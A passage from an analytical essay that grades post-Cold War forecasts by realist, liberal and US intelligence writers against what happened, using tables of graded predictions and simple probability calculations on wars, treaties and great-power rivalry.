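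Waltz had earlier said only "might", but in 2000 he was more definite. He called a country's choice not to become a great power a "structural anomaly" that would be hard to sustain, and he expected Japan to follow China to great-power rank "whether reluctantly or not". He also thought Japan's inhibitions about nuclear weapons would fade as memories of the Second World War did, but Japan has not built any. He gave no date, so this forecast cannot be scored, but the quarter-century since then counts against his view that status usually catches up with wealth "sooner" rather than later.

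Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) set a firmer deadline. It predicted that American dominance would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010, with Japan and Germany the leading candidates to become great powers. Layne based this on two earlier periods with a single dominant power, France from 1660 and Britain from 1860. New great powers rose to challenge both, but this took about 50 years each time. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, but applying the same interval to the United States would have put the rise of rivals nearer 2040.

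By 2010 neither Japan nor Germany had become a great power, but China's economy had grown from about 6% of the size of the American economy in 1990 to about 40%, at market exchange rates. This is substantial movement towards a world with more than one great power, so Layne's forecast counts as *right direction but wrong timing*, even though he focused mostly on Japan and Germany.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that no new great powers had emerged to balance the United States, "at least, not yet". He argued that critics were confusing a new balance of power with balancing behaviour, and that major states were already resisting American dominance in less obvious ways, such as using diplomacy and international law to restrain the United States or building up their economies before their armies. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his forecast much easier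 to satisfy, because a diplomatic objection could now count as support for his 1993 prediction that new great powers would emerge.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer argued in *The Unipolar Moment* (1991) that it would take decades, perhaps another generation, for powers equal to the United States to appear. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, he was rejecting a common belief that Europe, Japan and China would quickly rise as major powers. He was right that no equal would appear for at least two decades.

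William Wohlforth, a realist like Waltz, reached a similar conclusion in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He thought the American lead was too large for balancing to be worthwhile, and that any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its own neighbours first. He wrote that unipolarity might last as long as bipolarity had if Washington managed its position well. Bipolarity lasted about 45 years, so the forecast runs to the mid-2030s. The condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because people can always say afterwards that Washington managed badly. He also wrote that no state was likely to rival the United States in any basic element of power for many decades, which was wrong, since China overtook it in manufacturing output around 2010.

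Structural realism supported both Layne's forecast and Wohlforth's. The theory implies that states balance against a dominant power, but it doesn't specify how far ahead that power must be before they give up. Krauthammer and Wohlforth did better over the first 20 years, though a forecast of no change would have done about as well.

In 1993 Waltz wrote that NATO's years were numbered, though not its days. In 2000 he attributed the error to "an underestimation of America's folly". He argued that Washington had kept the alliance alive to maintain its hold on European foreign and military policy, and that a state stronger than any other can ignore structural pressures with little to fear in the short run. If so, his theory was least useful for predicting the behavior of the country that mattered most after 1991. He also expected in 2000 that troubles in the Balkans might halt NATO's enlargement,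 but the alliance has since grown from 19 members to 32.

### The war with Japan

In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted that the United States and Japan would fight within about 20 years. They argued that Washington had tolerated Japan's trade surpluses because it needed an ally against the Soviet Union, and that it no longer needed one. Japan imported nearly all its oil and most of its raw materials along sea routes that the US Navy controlled. They expected that as trade disputes worsened, Japan would rearm to protect its supplies and seek a sphere of influence in Asia, and that the United States would resist.

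The book appeared when Japan looked strongest. Its stock market had peaked at the end of 1989, and growth soon slowed from about 4% a year to about 1%. In 1991 Japan's economy was about 59% of the size of the American one. If Japan had continued to grow at 4% and the United States at 3%, the figure after 20 years, leaving exchange rates aside, would have been

0.59 × (1.04/1.03)²⁰ ≈ 72%.

Japan's economy was actually about 40% the size of America's in 2011. Slow growth only partly explains why the war that Friedman and LeBard predicted did not happen. In 1995 a strong yen briefly lifted Japan's economy to about 73% of America's, and the following year the two governments reaffirmed their alliance. Friedman and LeBard also wrongly assumed that a rich country dependent on trade would rather fight for its supply routes than let an ally guard them. In *The Next 100 Years* (2009), Friedman again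 predicted a war between the two countries, this time around 2050.

Waltz overestimated Japan for longer. In 2000, after Japan had stagnated for nearly a decade, he still judged it closer to great-power status than China was. Yet he also thought China could keep growing at 7% to 9% a year for another decade or more, which was slightly too cautious.

| Forecast | Condition | Due | Outcome | Grade |
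|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer: Europe more prone to war | Both superpowers leave and their alliances stop working | "Next decades" | US forces and NATO stayed | Cannot be scored |
| Mearsheimer: US likely to leave Europe | Soviet threat disappears | "Next decades" | US forces stayed | Wrong |
| Waltz: Germany or a West European state a great power | None | 2003–2013 | Did not happen | Wrong |
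| Waltz: Japan a great power | None | 2003–2013 | Did not happen | Wrong |
| Waltz: China a great power | None | 2003–2013 | Happened | Right |
| Layne: a multipolar world | None | 2000–2010 | China rising, not yet an equal | Right direction but wrong timing |
| Krauthammer: no equal to the US for decades | None | At least to 2011 | No equal | Right |
| Wohlforth: unipolarity may last as long as bipolarity | US plays its cards right | About 2035 | Open | Not yet due |
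| Friedman and LeBard: US–Japan war | None | About 2011 | Alliance continued | Wrong |

The table takes "might" and "may" as predictions, which is generous to Waltz on China and harsh on him about Japan and Germany.

### Ukraine as a test between two theories

The summer 1993 issue of *Foreign Affairs* carried two articles that implied opposite futures for Russia and Ukraine. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. He reasoned that the two countries shared a long, unprotected border, that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee. He thought the situation "ripe for the outbreak of security competition" (reprinted by E-International Relations) and added that it would be unusual if the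 two countries learned to live in harmony.

In his article *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Huntington expected the main conflicts of the future to follow the boundaries between civilizations, broad cultural groups that he defined largely by religion and history. By that reasoning, violence between Russians and Ukrainians should be unlikely, because both are Slavic and mostly Orthodox.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and launched a full-scale invasion of the country in 2022. Mearsheimer's forecast did much better than Huntington's, which had looked sounder for more than 20 years. Huntington had expected the kinship between Russians and Ukrainians to keep the peace, but President Putin used it to justify denying that Ukrainians were a separate nation.

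Mearsheimer's article also contained a prediction that failed within three years. He thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand its nuclear weapons to Russia, the state it feared most. Ukraine agreed to do so in January 1994 and had transferred the last warheads by June 1996, in return for money, fuel for its power stations and assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Later events can't settle whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons, as he advised. Supporters can argue that a nuclear Ukraine would have deterred the invasion, but Moscow had kept the launch codes, and a Ukrainian attempt to take control of the missiles might have started the war he wanted to prevent.

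Huntington qualified his forecast in his 1996 book, describing Ukraine as a "cleft" country with a fault line between a mainly Orthodox east and a west where many people belonged to a church loyal to the Pope. He thought the country might split, with more violence than in Czechoslovakia's peaceful separation but far less bloodshed than in Yugoslavia's. A 2018 article in E-International Relations said this seemed accurate, but the full-scale war has since killed many more people than the Yugoslav wars did. The country also did not split along his fault line, because largely Russian-speaking and Orthodox cities such as Kharkiv resisted the invasion. By 1996 Huntington had predicted both that Russians and Ukrainians would probably not fight and that Ukraine might break apart violently, so he could claim some credit whether there was peace or war.

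His wider thesis has no date and no expected rate of conflict, so it cannot be scored. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it look prescient, and E-International Relations counts them and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq among the thesis's successes. The political scientist Amitav Acharya raised a serious objection in Good Authority. If civilizations are the main source of conflict, most victims of Islamist terrorism should be non-Muslims, yet a 2011 US government report estimated that Muslims made up 82% to 97% of the dead whose religion could be determined. Acharya also noted that several prominent Muslim countries had joined the United States in fighting the Islamic State group.

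### Kennan's warning about NATO

In February 1997 George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in the *New York Times* against admitting Eastern European countries to NATO. He expected enlargement to inflame nationalist and anti-Western opinion in Russia, damage its democracy, bring back the atmosphere of the Cold War and push Russian foreign policy in directions Americans would not like. Kennan gave no dates, so the strict grade is *cannot be scored*, but his predictions were specific and all of them came true.

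People still dispute whether NATO enlargement was the cause. Those who think so point to NATO's 2008 promise that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, which came four months before Russia invaded Georgia. Critics reply that Ukraine had little chance of joining in early 2022, an argument made in a Quillette (2023) essay against Mearsheimer's account of the war. Finland and Sweden applied to join three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland's entry more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, but Russia did not attack Finland. Defenders of Kennan answer that Ukraine matters far more to Moscow than Finland does.

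President Yeltsin shelled the Russian parliament in 1993 and sent the army into Chechnya in 1994, so Russian democracy was in trouble years before NATO's first new members joined in 1999. That weakens the claim that enlargement caused its decline, though enlargement may still have made matters worse, and nobody can observe how Russia would have developed without it.

Waltz's related forecasts are easier to check individually. In 2000 he argued that NATO enlargement would push Russia towards China, which happened. He also thought it made further large cuts in nuclear weapons less likely, but Russia and the United States agreed on deep cuts in 2002 and 2010.

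### Were the realists right but early?

Since about 2017 American governments have openly treated China as their main rival, and in 2022 Russia began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Realists can reasonably say that their general outlook has held up. In the early 1990s many people thought great-power rivalry was over, and Fukuyama compared realists to doctors treating a disease that no longer existed. Anyone who planned on that view was less prepared for the 2020s than someone who had listened to Waltz.

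Waltz had his defence ready in advance. He wrote that realist theory is better at saying what will happen than when, and that a new balance which seemed slow to arrive would look, in historical perspective, like "the blink of an eye". But an undated forecast gains little from coming true. Suppose a sceptic thinks that serious rivalry has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. Over 35 years the sceptic still expects it with a probability of

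1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%.

Even if the theorist had been certain that rivalry would appear within those 35 years, its arrival would favour the theorist over the sceptic by only about two to one. If the theorist had been equally certain of rivalry within ten years and been right, the ratio would have been more than five to one, because the sceptic would have given that only an 18% chance. The sceptic's 2% yearly chance is invented, but for any constant yearly chance, a correct forecast is weaker evidence the longer the period it covers.

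Some undated forecasts are also easier to discredit than others. No number of quiet years can refute a forecast that rivalry will return, but a single war counts heavily against a forecast that two countries are unlikely to fight. Mearsheimer made the first kind of forecast about Ukraine and Huntington the second, so although Mearsheimer's did better, it was also harder to discredit.

The realists also had trouble predicting which powers would become rivals. A government that acted on the forecasts from 1990 to 1993 that gave dates would have prepared for Japanese and German challenges and a Europe without American troops. Waltz listed China as a possible rival, but he also listed every other plausible candidate except Russia, which he treated as a declining power. In 2011 Betts suggested that Mearsheimer's vision might fit best once China's power had fully grown, and it fits better now than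 it did in 2011.

Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that two evenly matched powers are the safest arrangement, but by 2001 he was warning of dangerous competition with a rising China. Betts remarked that if China becomes the second superpower, "one might think that Mearsheimer would be more relaxed than he is." A realist can answer that the dangerous period is the transition, before the two sides have settled the rules of their rivalry, and the repeated crises of the early Cold War support that answer. But unless the theory's supporters specify how long the transition should last, both a tense and a calm relationship between Washington and Beijing would be consistent with it.

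## Predicting peace and cooperation from trade, democracy and institutions

According to liberal theories of peace, whether states go to war depends on how they are governed, how they trade with one another and which rules they have agreed to follow. In 1990 all three seemed to be changing in ways that favored peace. A forecaster who believed these theories could expect less war and more cooperation over the next 25 years, regardless of the number of great powers.

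### Three routes to peace

The first basis for predicting peace is democracy. By 1990 researchers had found that democracies went to war about as often as other states but rarely fought each other. In *Primed for Peace* (1990), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave two reasons. Democratic ideology includes no claim to rule another democracy, and a government that wanted to attack one could not justify the war to its voters as liberation.

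Democratic peace theory predicts peace only between democracies, and pairs of democracies make up a smaller share of all country pairs than democracies do of all countries. At the 2016 peak, V-Dem counted 95 democracies among about 179 countries. Only (95 × 94)/(179 × 178) ≈ 28% of pairs consisted of two democracies, so even then the theory made no prediction for nearly three-quarters of pairs.

The second route to peace is trade. Countries that go to war lose their trade with each other, and a country that can buy oil or steel has less reason to seize it. World trade grew from about 39% of world output in 1990 to about 60% in 2008. But trade also makes countries dependent, which can frighten them. Although optimistic about Europe, Van Evera thought interdependence was more likely to cause war than peace, because it had driven Germany and Japan to seize sources of supply before the Second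 World War. He also expected Europe's open economic order to dissolve if other causes of conflict appeared.

Institutions are the third route to peace and cooperation. Two governments may both gain from scrapping missiles or cutting tariffs, but each worries that the other will cheat. Inspectors and tribunals make cheating easier to detect and punish, so promises become more believable. If this is right, the 1990s should have produced many agreements, and most of them should have lasted.

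### Peace in Europe and among rich states

Van Evera wrote partly to answer Mearsheimer, who expected Europe to become substantially more violent if the superpowers withdrew. He argued that eight causes of past wars had weakened, and thought three mattered most: the belief that conquest was easy, the influence of armies over public opinion, and the nationalist myths taught in schools. Nuclear weapons had made conquest far harder, and it had become less profitable. To keep control, an occupier would have to ban the free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers, but a modern economy could not run without them.

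He concluded that the risk of war in Europe might be greater than during the Cold War, "but only slightly so". He expected American forces to stay, Germany to remain peaceful and most of Eastern Europe to become democratic, a trend he called "bound to continue".

Van Evera was much more worried about the East. He counted at least nine potential border disputes and 13 ethnic minorities that might seek independence or be claimed by a neighbour, and warned that a break-up of Yugoslavia would add more. About 24 million Russians lived in other Soviet republics. He asked whether Ukraine and Belarus were colonies or in some sense part of Russia, and noted that no agreement between East and West settled whether Eastern European states could join NATO. These questions were still in dispute 30 years later. He was better at predicting where conflict might occur than how deadly it would be. The Yugoslav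 wars, which began in 1991, killed more than 100,000 people.

Robert Jervis made a narrower forecast in *The Future of World Politics* (1991/92). He thought war among the United States, Western Europe and Japan had become extremely unlikely because war would do them too much harm, they gained too much from peace, and their values had changed. He did not extend this forecast to Eastern Europe or the developing world.

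John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that war among developed countries was becoming obsolete, as duelling and slavery had, because people had come to find it repulsive and ridiculous. Van Evera replied that if the First World War had failed to discredit war, nothing could. He noted that Germans were producing a large literature celebrating war only a decade after 1918.

### The McDonald's theory

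In *Turning Swords into Beef-Burgers*, the columnist Thomas Friedman (1996) observed that no two countries with a McDonald's had ever fought each other. He said he was writing "tongue in cheek", but he seriously suggested that a country with a middle class large enough to support the restaurants might have too much to lose from war. He thought the chances of war between Israel, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia were minimal, but still worried about India and Pakistan because Pakistan had no McDonald's.

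Thomas Friedman's theory was that no two countries with McDonald's would go to war with each other. Pakistan got its first McDonald's in 1998, and the following year it fought India, which already had branches, in the mountains of Kargil. NATO also bombed Serbia in 1999, when Belgrade had several branches. *China's big mac attack* recounts that Friedman defended the theory by pointing to how quickly the Belgrade restaurants reopened after the bombing. Russia later fought Georgia and Ukraine, both of which had branches, and McDonald's sold its Russian business in 2022.

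Friedman's column also contained a better forecast. Francis Fukuyama told him that the income a country needed to attract a McDonald's was too low to guarantee peace, and that he "would not be surprised" if several such countries fought each other within ten years. By the end of 1999 they had. (India and Pakistan both had elected governments during the Kargil war, so it is also one of the most awkward cases for the claim that democracies do not fight each other.)

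Most of these forecasts had no end date, so the grading rule would normally make them impossible to score. But a forecast that peace will continue can fail in any year, so it is reasonable to check it at a fixed date. The table uses 2015 for these forecasts, except Fukuyama's, for which it uses 2006. For Van Evera's other forecasts, it uses the same "next decades" that Mearsheimer had in mind.

| Forecast | Outcome by the date | Grade | Since then |
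|---|---|---|---|
| Van Evera: US forces stay in Europe | Stayed | Right | Still there |
| Van Evera: most of Eastern Europe becomes democratic | Happened | Right | Some reversals, as in Hungary |
| Van Evera: risk of war in Europe only slightly higher | Wars in Yugoslavia, Chechnya and the Caucasus | Wrong | Full-scale war in Ukraine |
| Jervis: no war among rich democracies | None | Right | None |
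| Mueller: no war among developed states | None on a large scale | Right | Full-scale war in Ukraine |
| Friedman: no war between McDonald's countries | Two in 1999 alone | Wrong | More of them |
| Fukuyama: several such wars within ten years | Happened | Right | More of them |

Mueller's grade is generous, since Russian troops were already fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Much of Mueller's book was about peace between the Soviet bloc and the West, so a war between two industrial states in Europe is hard to exclude from the forecast, even if neither Russia nor Ukraine is rich enough to count as developed.

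The correct forecasts about rich democracies and great powers are also weaker evidence for the theories behind them than they seem. No great powers had fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, so a forecast of no change would have been right too. Structural realists could explain the same peace by nuclear weapons.

### War since 1990

The most widely used figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts a conflict once fighting over government or territory has killed 25 people in a calendar year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. Including civil wars, 65 conflicts involved at least one state in 2025, also a record. Thirteen of them reached 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992.

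The eight conflicts between states counted by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ranged in scale from clashes between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several of the others belonged to one regional confrontation involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. The count therefore overstates how many separate disputes turned violent, though the rise is still large.

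The program recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. About 76,500 were in deliberate attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan, and about 14,500 were in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. The other roughly 153,000 were battle deaths in conflicts involving states, and the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of them, or 62%.

A liberal forecaster from 1990 could fairly say that Russia is an autocracy and that none of these conflicts was between two rich democracies. The expectation that rich democracies would not fight each other has held up, but the broader expectation that more trade and institutions would mean fewer wars has done badly. Trade between Russia and the European Union was worth more than €200 billion in 2021, and it did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine the next year.

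### A statistical projection to 2050

*Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) was more careful than the optimistic forecasts of the 1990s. It estimated how often countries had moved between peace, minor conflict and major conflict from 1970 to 2009, and how the chances of each move depended on conditions such as population, infant mortality, education, dependence on oil and fighting in neighbouring countries. It then used projections of population and education to simulate conflict year by year to 2050, with a war in one simulated year raising the risk of war in the next.

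Håvard Hegre and his colleagues predicted that the share of countries with an internal armed conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. *Our world* (2014), an article on Hegre's work, reported that only two countries would have conflicts that killed 1,000 or more people a year in 2050.

A modest change in risk is enough to produce a fall of this size. Suppose that 2% of peaceful countries enter a conflict each year and 11% of those in conflict leave it. The share in conflict settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.11) ≈ 15%. If development cuts the first figure to 1%, the share falls to about 8%. (These rates are invented, but they show how better schooling and health could halve the amount of conflict without ending any war sooner.)

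In *Peace on Earth?*, Hegre and Nygård wrote that the world "should continue to grow ever more peaceful". They published it at an unlucky time, on 12 June 2014, two days after Islamic State captured Mosul.

The share of countries in conflict had not fallen by 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted conflicts in 35 countries, about 18% of the world's roughly 195. A steady decline from 15% to 7% would have reached about 12%, or 23 countries, by then. The comparison isn't exact because Rustad included wars between states, while the projection covered only internal conflicts. But for the count to fall to 23, twelve of the 35 countries would need to have fought only other states, and several that fought a neighbour in 2025, including India, Pakistan and Thailand, also have long-running insurgencies. The forecast is for 2050, so it is too early to grade it.

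The model was much better at predicting which countries would have wars. In *Can We Predict Civil War?* (2021), Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk checked its forecasts for 2010 to 2018. If a probability of at least 30% counts as a prediction of war, the model predicted nearly 70% of the wars, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. With a threshold of 50%, it predicted only 30% of them, but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.6%. It correctly predicted conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria and was poor at predicting when a war would start.

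Some of this success was easy, because most countries at war one year are still at war the next. The errors were also concentrated in the region that most affected the global forecast. Hegre and colleagues had expected the steepest decline in Western Asia and North Africa, where the Arab uprisings of 2011 led to several large wars. The model had no variable for political upheaval. It distinguished well between countries (good resolution, in Brier score terms), but its probabilities for this region were too low.

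### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) gathered evidence that many kinds of violence had declined, and attributed the decline to stronger states, commerce, literacy and changing values. On war, Pinker drew heavily on Mueller. He emphasised that the decline could reverse, but he thought it had real causes and was not just luck.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset tested whether the quiet period after 1945 could be due to luck. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which began about once every two years, and found that a process that never changed would produce a similar quiet period fairly often. He estimated that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

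It takes this long because the sizes of wars vary so much. Clauset estimates that the chance of a war exceeding a given number of deaths falls with roughly the 0.53 power of that number, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4). A handful of wars cause most of the deaths, as the war in Ukraine did in 2025, and a few decades without such a war are weak evidence about the underlying risk.

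Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from two thousand years of data on armed conflict. The deadliest wars were so far apart that 70 years without one was unremarkable. Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), looked at how often states used force when they had the opportunity. He found a drop at the end of the Cold War but no long decline before it, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

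Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020) used much the same data as Clauset but found a change. They examined the full range of war sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and concluded that the distribution had probably shifted towards smaller wars around 1950.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. There were two world wars in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, or one every 65 years. If that rate had never changed, the chance of none in the 81 years since would be

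e^(−81/65) ≈ 29%,

which is nothing unusual. But great powers fought each other in at least seven wars over the same 130 years, including the Crimean War and the wars between Prussia and its rivals. That is one every 18.6 years, and the chance of none in the 73 years since the Korean War is

e^(−73/18.6) ≈ 2%.

There is good evidence that great powers fight each other less often, but very little that the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen. Both calculations assume that wars start independently, and the second also depends on which states count as great powers.

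Nuclear weapons could explain both results. Van Evera pointed out that if they only made states more cautious, wars would be fewer but far more destructive, and as many people might die in the long run. He was optimistic because he thought they also made conquest nearly impossible. We cannot separate their effect from that of trade or democracy using the record since 1945, because all three spread over the same decades. A forecaster can reasonably put the yearly chance of great-power war below the pre-1945 rate, but the liberal theories have not been proven to be the reason.

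### Clinton on China, trade and the internet

Liberal forecasts were also used in the debate over whether China should join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and enforces trade rules. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, President Bill Clinton (2000) asked Congress to give China permanent normal trading status. He argued that foreign competition would shrink the state-owned companies through which the Communist Party housed, employed and schooled people. The party would then have fewer means of control, and people who had gained economic freedom would "demand a greater say". He also expected cheaper phones and computers to spread liberty, and joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

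The early steps in Clinton's forecast happened. He expected the number of internet addresses in China to rise from 9 million to over 20 million that year, and official Chinese figures put internet users at 22.5 million by December. State-sector employment fell by about two-fifths between 1995 and 2005. Yet China did not liberalise politically, so the forecast failed for the same reason as Rowen's, which was that economic change did not lead to the expected political change. The government also learned to control the internet by filtering foreign sites, making Chinese companies censor their own users and requiring people to register under their real names.

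Clinton hedged more than people remember. He said that WTO membership would not create a free society in China overnight or guarantee political reform, and a week earlier he had told employees of an internet company that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". That prediction has no deadline, so it cannot be scored, though 26 years of Chinese innovation under one-party rule count heavily against it. His claim that membership would change China more than exclusion would cannot be scored either, because nobody can observe a China that stayed outside the WTO.

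### Which agreements took effect, and which lasted?

Clinton also argued that the WTO would subject important Chinese decisions to binding outside review for the first time. The WTO did rule against both China and the United States. But the United States thought the WTO's appeals body had exceeded its powers, and blocked the appointment of new members until too few remained to hear a case. Since December 2019, a government that loses a dispute has been able to stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal, because the appeals body cannot hear it.

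A forecast that countries will "reach an agreement" can therefore mean several things. The table tracks ten well-known agreements, most of them from the 1990s. START I and its successors limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | January 1993 | Never | Russia withdrew in 2002 |
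| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | In force |
| WTO agreement | April 1994 | January 1995 | In force, without a working appeals body |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Never | Nine required ratifications missing |
| Mine Ban Treaty | December 1997 | March 1999 | In force, but five European members have left |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | From March 1998 | February 2005 | In force, but no targets since 2020 |
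| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | July 1998 | July 2002 | In force |
| Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads | May 2002 | June 2003 | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

Eight of the ten took effect. Of those eight, four still impose their main obligations, if we count the WTO despite its broken appeals system. The chance that a signed agreement from this list still works today is therefore

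8/10 × 4/8 = 40%.

Ten famous treaties are not a random sample, and START I hardly counts as a failure, since it expired after running its full term. The 40% applies only to agreements that governments had already signed. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the ban on biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and rich countries abandoned talks on a foreign investment treaty in 1998. Anyone forecasting from the start of negotiations, including those over AI, has to multiply the 40% by the chance of reaching a signed agreement.

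The rules for taking effect made a big difference to whether these treaties came into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, while the test-ban treaty needed it from 44 named states, including India, which had already refused to sign. Even if each of the 44 independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 41% (0.98⁴⁴). The United States signed the test-ban treaty on the first day, but its Senate voted it down in 1999. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

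A treaty can also stay in force while members violate it. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Mongolia, a member of the International Criminal Court, hosted President Putin in 2024 and did not arrest him, despite the court's warrant. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the court or the Mine Ban Treaty, so neither agreement binds the states with the most military power.

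The test-ban treaty is a partial exception in the other direction. It has never taken legal effect, but its monitoring stations operate around the world, and in the 25 years after the 1998 Indian and Pakistani tests, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. A forecaster in 1996 could therefore have been right that nuclear testing would nearly stop but wrong that the treaty would enter into force within a decade.

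## The US intelligence outlooks for 2010 and 2015

Most of the forecasters discussed above argued from a theory of their own. The National Intelligence Council, a small office that writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies as a whole, instead gathered specialists with many different views and drafted a single text from what they said. This process produced *Global Trends 2010* (1997) and *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the first two editions of a series that later reached a seventh.

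### How the Council wrote them

In autumn 1996 the Council and the Institute for National Strategic Studies held a series of conferences at the National Defense University. Academics, journalists, business people and officials took part, and the organisers promised not to attribute their remarks. Barry Lowenkron, who ran the Council's analytic group, drafted the text, and the Council's chairman, the Harvard economist Richard Cooper, led further discussions of it. It went to a small circle of readers in February 1997 and to the public in November.

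According to a note at the front, *Global Trends 2010* aims to present the most likely consequences of global trends for each region in 2010. It does not try to "forecast" surprises, on the grounds that sharp breaks with the past are rare.

They were right that any particular break is rare, but rare events add up. Suppose that ten upheavals each have a 10% chance of happening within the period and that they are independent. The most likely course in each case is that nothing happens, so an author who follows the 1997 rule leaves out all ten. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens is

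1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Each judgment in such a text is sensible, but the world it describes, one with no upheavals, has only a 35% chance of occurring.

The second outlook, *Global Trends 2015*, took 15 months. According to its official edition, the Council co-sponsored 13 conferences on subjects from migration to the arms industry. Enid Schoettle, an adviser to the Council's chairman, coordinated the work and was a principal drafter, and the Council's regional and subject specialists contributed sections. A group of outside experts discussed the draft in October 2000. One of them, Cooper, had overseen the first outlook, so the review was not fully independent. This time *Global Trends 2015* included a page of possible "discontinuities" and an appendix with four alternative futures, but the main text still described the trends the drafters thought most likely.

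### Fourteen claims and what happened

The table below grades 14 claims from the two outlooks. They cover the main subjects but are only a small selection, so the share that came true does not measure the accuracy of the whole series.

| Published | Claim | Due | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | World population passes 7 billion | 2010 | About 7 billion | Right |
| 1997 | Real income per person grows by over 2% a year | 2010 | Just under 2% at market exchange rates, about 2.5% adjusted for local prices | Right |
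| 1997 | North Korea is transformed and military tension in Korea ends | About 2012 | Same regime, now with nuclear weapons | Wrong |
| 1997 | Saddam Hussein is gone | 2010 | Overthrown in 2003 | Right |
| 1997 | Russia is too weak to project force beyond its close neighbours | 2010 | Invaded Georgia, a neighbour, in 2008 | Right |
| 2000 | Russia cannot project significant conventional power | 2015 | Seized Crimea and intervened in Syria | Wrong |
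| 1997 | China does not become the region's dominant military power | 2010 | US forces still stronger | Right |
| 1997 | A Palestinian state exists in fact, if not in law | 2010 | No such state | Wrong |
| 1997 | India becomes a major economic power | 2010 | Among the ten largest economies | Right |
| 1997 | An enlarged NATO remains Europe's main alliance | 2010 | Grew from 16 members to 28 | Right |
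| 1997 | No movement emerges on a global scale to threaten US interests | 2010 | Al-Qaeda attacked on several continents | Wrong |
| 2000 | Terrorists keep attacking Americans, with those from the Middle East and Southwest Asia the likeliest threat | 2015 | Happened | Right |
| 2000 | World growth returns to the rates of the 1960s and early 1970s | 2015 | About 3% a year, against more than 5% then | Wrong |
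| 2000 | US global influence is unparalleled | 2015 | Still true | Right |

Nine of the 14 claims were right. The grade for income is generous, since the forecast did not specify how to compare prices between countries. The grade for al-Qaeda is debatable. The group already existed in 1997 and never came close to matching American power, but it killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and drew the country into a 20-year war in Afghanistan, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no movement would threaten US interests on a global scale.

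Most of the correct forecasts were that existing conditions would continue. Russia would stay weak, the United States would stay strong and ahead of China, and populations and incomes would keep growing. The forecast that NATO would enlarge was bolder and contradicted Waltz's view that the alliance would fade, but NATO had already invited three new members before the public edition came out.

Only three of the claims predicted a political break: the transformation of North Korea, a Palestinian state and the departure of Saddam Hussein. Only the last came true. The Council did better on Mexico. It expected multiparty competition to end the dominance of the party that had governed since 1929, and that party lost the presidency in 2000.

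The forecast that a Palestinian state would function before gaining world recognition was wrong. By 2015 more than 130 governments recognised a Palestinian state, but Israel still controlled the West Bank's borders and most of its land, and a rival Palestinian movement, Hamas, ran Gaza.

Only one of the two forecasts about Russian power held up, although both rested on the Council's view that a small economy could not pay for a strong army. In 2000 the Council calculated that even with growth of 5% a year, Russia's economy would be less than a fifth of the size of America's in 2015. At market exchange rates it was about 7%. Russia nevertheless rebuilt enough of its forces to take Crimea in 2014 and to change the course of the Syrian war from September 2015. As with Rowen's forecast for China, a correct economic premise led to a wrong political conclusion.

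### The two financial crises

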